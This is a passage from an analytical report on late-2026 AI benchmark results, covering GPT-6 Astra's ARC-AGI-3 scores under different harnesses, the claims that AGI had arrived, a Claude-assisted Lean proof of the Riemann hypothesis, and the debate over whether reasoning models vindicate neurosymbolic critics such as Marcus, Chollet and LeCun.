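The two men ended up with fairly similar views. A model that states the rules before it has moved must be recognising the type of game, since it has had no chance to learn them by playing. Practice on similar games could explain why Opus 5 gained so much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, but it doesn't easily explain why the model also gained on Witness, which is private. Ning compared this with programming, where models first mastered the popular benchmarks and later became useful for a wider range of work. He expected ARC-AGI-3 to get the most training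 effort first, and thought models could get better at abstract reasoning in general as researchers added harder and stranger cases.

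## September to December 2026: GPT-6 Astra and the claims of AGI

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than six weeks after Claude Opus 5 set the ARC-AGI-3 record at 30%. ARC Prize published its own results the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize ran both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

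| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard harness, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

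Higher effort usually made a run cheaper, probably because a model that thinks longer wastes fewer moves, and each move requires more paid calls to the model. If each run's reported cost covers all 55 semi-private games, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

### What each harness keeps

A model plays a game through a long series of requests, each containing the current state of the game and a prompt for the next action. The model retains nothing between requests unless the software resends earlier material.

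Throughout a game, the Standard harness sends back the notes the model has chosen to write, but not the hidden reasoning it produced before replying. In cd82, the game with the bucket and the paint, Astra might conclude in its hidden reasoning that one key rotates the bucket and that the picture in the corner is probably the target. If it writes down only the first conclusion, it has to work out the second again.

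The Provider Adapter also preserves the reasoning itself, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, a process called compaction condenses it so the model can keep using its earlier work. OpenAI designed both features for its own model.

Some press reports suggested that the adapter let Astra remember earlier attempts at the same game. ARC Prize describes only memory between requests. That is a much smaller advantage, since a person playing for the first time also remembers what they were thinking a move ago.

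### Did the harness earn the score?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, took the gap as evidence that the software around Astra had produced the near-perfect result. Her best evidence is in the bottom row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

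The opposite reading is that the Standard harness left the model without something it normally has. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that both runs used the same model and differed only in how much of its own thinking it could retain.

The 96.7% does not fit easily with a simple version of either account. The effort setting made little difference once Astra had the adapter, since all six adapter scores fall within about three points of each other. But the adapter still added more than 60 points at "none", a setting that presumably leaves little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit there must have come from something else, perhaps from keeping more of the visible conversation. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's features separately, so this is a guess.

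With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra could still have reasoned in its visible replies, as ordinary language models did before o1. This might explain the oddest result in the Standard column, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). At "none", it may have reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness kept, whereas at "low" it may have used hidden reasoning, which the harness discarded.

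Memory matters a great deal, but it does not supply a strategy for playing the games. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains any knowledge of the games, whereas some of the harnesses built in March came with instructions written for ARC-AGI-3. So the second reading seems the better account of what Astra can do. Constantin's headline goes too far, because a model that could not work out the rules would have gained little from remembering its failures.

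She is right about comparisons between models, though. The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. The Next Web, where she writes, had used it too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in about two months. A fair test of the adapter's contribution would give Sol and Opus 5 the equivalent features from their own makers. If they also came close to 100%, memory would largely explain their earlier low scores. ARC Prize's launch results include the adapter only for Astra.

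Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and closed to rivals. That is true of OpenAI's hidden reasoning, but ARC Prize documents both approaches in its open-source testing repository and plans to report both kinds of result from now on, labelled as such. With this change, ARC Prize concedes part of what people had argued in March, when it kept harness results off its main leaderboard. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra falls short of that standard.

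### Fewer moves than the median player

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human efficiency by the benchmark's measure.

This was a concession, because before launching ARC-AGI-3 the organisers had expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions, even on games that a model could finish. They found instead that the best models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play it about as efficiently as people do.

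Leaving out everyone who got stuck makes the human baseline harder to beat, while paying testers for each finished game probably makes it easier. The 96% applies only to the adapter, and ARC Prize gave no equivalent figure for the Standard harness.

A larger uncertainty is how much practice Astra had before the test, which a count of moves doesn't include. The public games had been online for more than five months by then, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained Astra on similar games. Such training would have helped less with the semi-private games, most of which work differently from the public ones.

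Astra's notes are better evidence that it had understood the games. In s5i5, a game about rotating and resizing mechanisms, it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" to record the level and the position of a hub. It listed the coordinates for each control and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In wa30, it tracked the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize called the notes Astra's own shorthand for a symbolic model of each game.

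In May, ARC Prize had found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In its notes, Astra connected an action's effect to its purpose. The warning by Kambhampati's group about trusting such text applies less here, because in the Standard harness Astra relied on its notes for information from earlier turns, so useless notes would have made it waste moves.

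ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that let the model write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

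### Brockman, Huang and the word AGI

At the launch news conference on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in a couple of years people would probably look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials.

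Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. According to Diario TI, he added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units and that another 400,000 processors would soon be in use. Huang is not a neutral observer, since his company sells the chips.

OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A puzzle game can't test whether a model meets that description. The most relevant results OpenAI published were for office work and computer use, and they were good but not decisive. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which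 tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of workplace tasks, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* noted in October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version covering 44 occupations, and Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position on it. On the firm's broader Intelligence Index, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol. If the eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 had come from a general leap in ability, one would expect at least some of it to appear there. (The index combines many tests, and a large gain on one kind of task can disappear into losses on others.)

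Two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, had a different worry, which was that OpenAI had changed several published figures after the launch. They told Fortune that this looked like "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes until a high score appears. For example, a draft that OpenAI had given journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the website listed 99.9%. This change has a more innocent explanation, since both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, one at maximum effort and the other at high effort. OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of six runs, which is still selective but raised the score by only 1.3 points.

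ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove this ability. Unlike ordinary life, the benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. But in a statement for OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. The organisation also described it as a step change in what leading models can do.

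Chollet and Knoop reviewed ARC Prize's post before publication. ARC Prize declined to claim AGI in it, which is consistent with what the two had said for years. That decision is harder to reconcile with the test Chollet proposed in December 2024, which was whether people can still invent tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. For its next benchmark, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve further. Most people would not find either easy. The organisers may find simple tasks that capture them, but if they can't, the benchmark will measure something other than the gap Chollet described. Chollet's complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI appeared in the press again in October, but it dates from 2024 and is not about Astra.

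### Marcus's two replies

Gary Marcus posted his first reaction, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), within hours of the launch and labelled it very tentative. He called the model "pretty impressive" and said that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that Astra's notes included symbolic models, which he had recommended for years.

His main question was how robust that ability was. He suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and would do best where a computer can check the answer. He also complained that OpenAI had explained little about how the system worked, and that enthusiasts but not sceptics had been able to try it early.

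The complaint about access is only partly fair, because ARC Prize had tested Astra before the launch, and its founders had been among the best-known sceptics of language models. But their test covers one kind of task. Marcus wanted people to look for failures in other kinds, and a demonstration by invited users is a poor way to find them.

Marcus's more concrete standard was a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. On 3 September he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had achieved any of the ten, and that he would like to see whether Astra could. By 6 September he thought it might manage one or two, according to Diario TI. He said this in a reply to Huang, whom he criticised for offering neither a definition of AGI nor enough evidence.

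The list has an advantage over most arguments about AGI because Marcus committed to it before seeing the results. It is still one critic's standard, and his move from none to "one or two" within three days suggests he had not yet had time to check Astra against it carefully.

### A perfect score in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC Prize had confirmed the result. The article does not name the harness used. If it was the adapter, the score rose by a tenth of a point from September. If it was the Standard harness, the score rose by 37 points, and Astra met the condition that ARC Prize set for a future AGI.

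Users were less impressed, complaining that the model stopped in the middle of long tasks to ask strange questions, repeated steps in loops and gave answers that were hard to interpret. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, no better than the September model. An OpenAI employee attributed some of the difference between early reviews and public reactions to changes the company made just before the release, after some reviewers had already tried the model.

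OpenAI's own tests were more favorable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the new Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had found o3's results exciting in 2024, concluded in early December that the model was more intelligent but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". He continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5. These are impressions and company figures, but they fit Marcus's September warning that a top ARC score would be little evidence of reliability in everyday work.

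### The Riemann proof

The autumn's strongest evidence came from mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical arguments step by step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, mathlib, declared their "full confidence" that it was correct, Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*. A self-described physics graduate student claimed to have found a fatal flaw, and some AI sceptics spread the claim widely, but the experts' verdict has not been overturned.

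On 22 November, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons for not treating Claude as AGI. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided Claude for months, which Marcus thought would have been unnecessary if Claude were AGI. The work relied on Lean and on mathlib, to which people had contributed more than two million lines over many years, and medicine and business have no comparable resource. The proof ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques or concepts.

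He compared it with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. The comparison fits the tools better than the model, because Lean is as specialised as a chess program, while Claude is a general language model that people also use for writing and software. The proof's length is not evidence of blind search, for the same reason that o3's token count was not. A program could not have found such a proof by trying arguments at random.

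Some of his objections were soon out of date. Mowshowitz reported that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. He also reported a proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Further results make it harder to regard the first as a special case, though they are all still in mathematics. Singal notes that Alpöge gave Claude more credit than he gave himself. That weakens the idea that Claude was only an assistant, but Marcus is right that nobody had simply typed in the problem and waited for an answer.

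Omni's *AI-chefen*, a Swedish summary of a report in *Nature*, quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard calling the proof a historic milestone. But the mathematician Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found Alpöge's four-page account of it messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before releasing it. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand why the result is true.

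Marcus counted the result as support for his 2024 prediction that methods which depend on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, drew a far more alarming conclusion from nearly the same premise. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky argued that the methods should work for anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at making AI.

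Their disagreement depends largely on how much of AI research a computer can check. A computer can measure whether a change makes a model faster or raises its score, but judging whether an idea is worth pursuing is much harder to automate. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes a preprint in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do research on their own. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers capably enough, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. The papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". The study came out before Astra and well before the Riemann proof, so later models might do better.

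## Do reasoning models vindicate the critics?

As the scores rose, some critics replied that AI companies were succeeding because they had adopted the critics' ideas. Chollet said this about o3 in December 2024. Marcus said it about o3 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, and about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If they are right, the ARC results support their theories.

### What Chollet and Marcus had recommended

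Chollet had called "deep learning-guided program search" the best path to AGI. In December 2024, ARC Prize described o3 as a form of this method and called its score "a clear confirmation" that such a search is powerful. But Chollet objected that o3 wrote its programs in English and relied on human-labelled examples, so by his own account OpenAI had adopted only part of his idea.

Marcus's idea is broader. Since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he has argued that AI needs three things from classical programming, alongside neural networks, which would do the learning. The first is variables, which let one rule, such as *y* = 3*x* + 2, work for any number. The second is structured representations, which keep "horse rides astronaut" distinct from "astronaut rides horse". The third is database-like records, which keep facts about an individual separate from facts about its kind.

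Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that OpenAI had in effect conceded the point by connecting its models to a code interpreter, which runs Python programs the model writes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that OpenAI was now putting programs inside, and that companies were "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". Chollet had written on X in 2024 that a language model with a code interpreter was "obviously" neurosymbolic.

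### Three tests of the claim

The word "neurosymbolic" is too loose to settle whether reasoning models vindicate the critics. Marcus himself says in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) that it covers "a very large universe". Others in the field use it more narrowly. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) presents the approach as an alternative to ever more computing power, chain-of-thought prompting and alignment by reinforcement learning, a list that comes close to describing how companies make reasoning models.

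The critics' claim of vindication would be strong if a system had a human-designed symbolic component separate from its neural network and did clearly worse without it.

Some systems come close to meeting all three conditions. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes a hybrid in which a neural network recognises patterns and a symbolic planner chooses the actions. It succeeded at a three-block task 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. On an unseen four-block version, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models failed completely. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, told Scientific American that a neural network needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about objects in a scene, but only a tenth as many when a symbolic algorithm handled the relations between the objects.

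The systems that critics cite most often fit the conditions less well.

| System | Is the symbolic part separate? | Designed or learned? | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview with many samples | Yes, if a program counted the votes | Designed | 87.5% with 1,024 samples, 75.7% with six |
| A model that calls a Python interpreter | Yes | People designed the interpreter, and the model learned to write code for it | Large on some tasks, small on others |
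| Astra's shorthand for game rules | No | Learned | Unknown |

### Votes and search

The difference between o3-preview's two scores is only a partial test, because OpenAI presumably took a vote among the six samples too. A fuller test would need a single-sample score, which ARC Prize did not publish.

Marcus considers aggregating many results a technique borrowed from symbolic AI. Counting identical grids is a symbolic procedure, but a trivial one that contains no knowledge of the puzzles. Chollet's claim needed a more substantial procedure, a search guided by an evaluator, and the evidence that o3 used one is weak.

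Chollet's idea has better support from systems that outside developers built. Greenblatt's method was very close to what Chollet recommended. Poetiq's refinement loop, also a designed procedure separate from the model, greatly improved Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro soon did better without the loop. A component can therefore pass all three tests with one model and be unnecessary for the next. Google may have trained its model to do something similar internally, but in that case the model itself learned the procedure.

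### Python and other tools

Marcus said the results from the launch of Grok 4 "seal the deal." According to Scientific American, xAI reported that the model scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions. Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several AI agents, scored 44.4%.

The tools included web search as well as code execution, so the 13-point gain doesn't show how much Python helped. Looking up a fact online gives a model new information, which is different from reasoning better with the information it has. That difference remains even if, as Marcus could reply, databases belong to the symbolic tradition too.

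Marcus also read xAI's chart as a sign that scaling without tools was reaching diminishing returns, although he noted that the units on its horizontal axis were unclear. Without clear units, the curve doesn't show how much extra computation each gain required.

The ConceptARC study by Mitchell's group isolated the effect of Python more cleanly. Python greatly improved o3's accuracy on puzzles shown as images but barely helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 solved most of the text versions without Python. The Tower of Hanoi results are more favourable to Marcus, because models did much better when they could write a program than when they had to list every move.

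The division of labour between the Python interpreter and the neural network complicates Marcus's argument. Python runs a program reliably, but the network has to work out which program to write. Marcus acknowledges that the network still depends heavily on similarity to its training examples when it writes code, and that the code can be badly wrong on unfamiliar problems. The interpreter therefore makes up for the network's unreliable execution but not for its weakness with novelty. Marcus also says that adding an interpreter to a language model may not lead to AGI.

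Marcus made a bolder claim in 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it IF-THEN rules. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." The leaked code does include a separate component that people designed. But to support his conclusion, he would have to compare the same model with and without those rules, and the same rules with a weaker model, and he offered neither comparison.

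### Symbols that Astra wrote for itself

Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra builds and manipulates symbolic models of the games it plays, though he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. His reaction is understandable, because Astra's notes contain variables, explicit relations and plans, the sort of thing he had said AI would need.

But OpenAI did not supply the notation, as far as anyone outside the company knows. ARC Prize calls it an "on-the-fly algebraic shorthand" and says it is not a full programming language. In the Standard harness, the network that writes the notes also reads them on a later turn and infers what follows from them, with no interpreter running them.

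In July 2025 Marcus stressed that companies were building symbolic abilities into models instead of letting the models learn them. Astra learned its shorthand, so the two vindications support different theories. If a neural network learns to use symbols well, Marcus was right that symbols matter, but wrong if he thought engineers had to build them in.

Some people who work on hybrid systems would still welcome the result. Mao told Scientific American that she ultimately hoped for systems that invent their own symbolic representations and algorithms, which Astra did in a small way.

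It also isn't clear how much the shorthand contributed to Astra's score. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, which scored much lower, so writing in symbols alone was not enough. A good experiment would have Astra record the same information in ordinary sentences and compare the results, but ARC Prize reported no such run. It did give Astra a place to run its own code in the separate PRO-LONG tests, but its report doesn't include a score showing what the code added.

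### LeCun's different complaint

LeCun calls hybrid, or neurosymbolic, approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American. He and Marcus agree that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but Marcus's explanation of why the newer systems work contradicts LeCun's view of hybrids.

In October 2024, a month after o1 came out, LeCun repeated his complaint about fixed effort in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024). He said reasoning takes a variable number of steps and involves searching among possibilities. At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, he dismissed systems that generate vast numbers of token sequences and use a second network to choose one. *Meta’s AI Boss Just Called LLMs ‘Simplistic’* reports that he compared this to "writing a program without knowing how to write a program".

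He later classified such systems more neutrally. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that "there's no search in a pure LLM" and that models which generate candidates and select among them are "no longer pure LLMs". By this definition, o3 would not be a pure language model if it worked as Chollet imagined. DeepSeek's R1 would still be one, because it has no second network choosing its answers, yet it writes more on harder problems. A pure language model can therefore vary its effort, which was half of what LeCun had said reasoning required.

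LeCun could answer that a long chain of text is not the kind of search he means. He wants a world model, which Brown University (2026) quotes him defining as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An AI with such a model could try out actions in it before taking any. In January 2026, New Savanna (2026) quoted a press report in which he said current language models "absolutely cannot" plan this way.

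That claim was too strong even then, since o1-preview had solved nearly all the small block-stacking problems in 2024. Astra's PRO-LONG runs are a more direct counterexample. The program Astra wrote to predict the guards' patrols in a maze is a world model by LeCun's definition, though only of a small, completely predictable world.

His deeper argument is about the physical world, where a model cannot assign a probability to every possible next frame of a video as it can to every possible next word. He therefore wants networks that learn to ignore unpredictable details and predict the rest, much as the ideal gas law predicts pressure without tracking each molecule. The ARC games are small and have no random events, so even a perfect score on them would not test this argument.

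By mid-2026 LeCun was aiming most of his criticism at how language models handle real signals, such as video and industrial sensor data. He now considers the models effective at writing code and manipulating symbols, Iakovou reports in *Yann LeCun wants to move artificial intelligence beyond the monoculture of LLMs*. In July he told an audience that they were "completely useless, essentially" for real signals, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

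### The bitter lesson

The strongest case against the critics comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into AI and keep losing to general methods (search and learning) that use more computation. He told *Nature* in 2025 that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

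Reasoning models fit this history well. DeepSeek built R1 by training its base model further with a general method, without changing the architecture. The programmer antirez argued in early 2025 that R1 was still predicting the next token, with no explicit symbolic reasoning. He cited the S1 paper, which found that about 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model to reason in long chains. He inferred that pretraining must already have created most of what a model needs to reason. He thought critics who said o1 and R1 were "not just LLMs" were changing the terminology to avoid admitting a mistake.

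OpenAI's programming results support the same conclusion, since an early o3 beat o1-ioi without the hand-built selection system that o1-ioi used. Astra later developed its symbolic shorthand as it played, although people had argued for decades that engineers would have to provide symbolic tools of this kind.

In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell herself borrowed Sutton's phrase, suggesting that the 2024 results be called "the bitter lesson of ARC". She was referring to the prize contestants, whose methods had disappointed her, and not to o3. She conceded that computation had worked on ARC, but not that ARC had measured what she cared about.

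Chollet has a partial answer, because Sutton's general methods include search. A program search guided by a trained network doesn't refute either man's position. The two disagree mainly about how much structure people should give the programs.

DeepSeek's training recipe is also a better example for the critics than any system in the table. People wrote the programs that checked R1-Zero's answers during training, and those programs were separate from the network. They seem to have been necessary, since DeepSeek did not trust a neural network to do this. Kambhampati, who had long recommended reliable checkers, has the best claim to vindication here. But a program that checks whether two numbers match contains no theory of reasoning, and reinforcement learning has always relied on rewards from outside the network.

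### What the critics had opposed

Marcus and Chollet can also say that reasoning models never contradicted them, because they had denied only that more pretraining would be enough. Marcus says his 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was about scaling "as it was then defined (pretraining data and compute)". In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus still argue against the view that "scaling is all you need".

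Some prominent people said things close to this. Hinton told the journalist Karen Hao in 2020 that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything", and pointed out that GPT-3 was about a thousand times smaller than the brain. But in the passage of Hao's book that Marcus reprints, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever expected to need better network designs as well as more data and computation. By June 2024, according to Patel, many believers in scaling privately expected to add some way for models to think longer. So by then, fewer insiders held the extreme view than one would guess from the slogan.

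The critics had often claimed more than this too. Hao summarises Marcus's 2019 position as saying that neural networks would never understand causes "with any amount of data or compute", and Marcus quotes her summary without objecting. That claim would apply to Astra as much as to GPT-3. Yet when Astra works out what each key does in an unfamiliar game, it is learning about cause and effect, at least in a simple setting. Chollet's statement that language models lacked the ability to recombine what they know is also broader than a complaint about pretraining, unless he counts o1 and R1 as something other than language models.

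R1 is good evidence for the critics' narrower point about pretraining. The reasoning stages added only about 5% to the compute used to train V3 but doubled its AIME score, and nobody would expect 5% more pretraining to do that. DeepSeek needed a different kind of training, although it worked so well only because it started from a large pretrained model.
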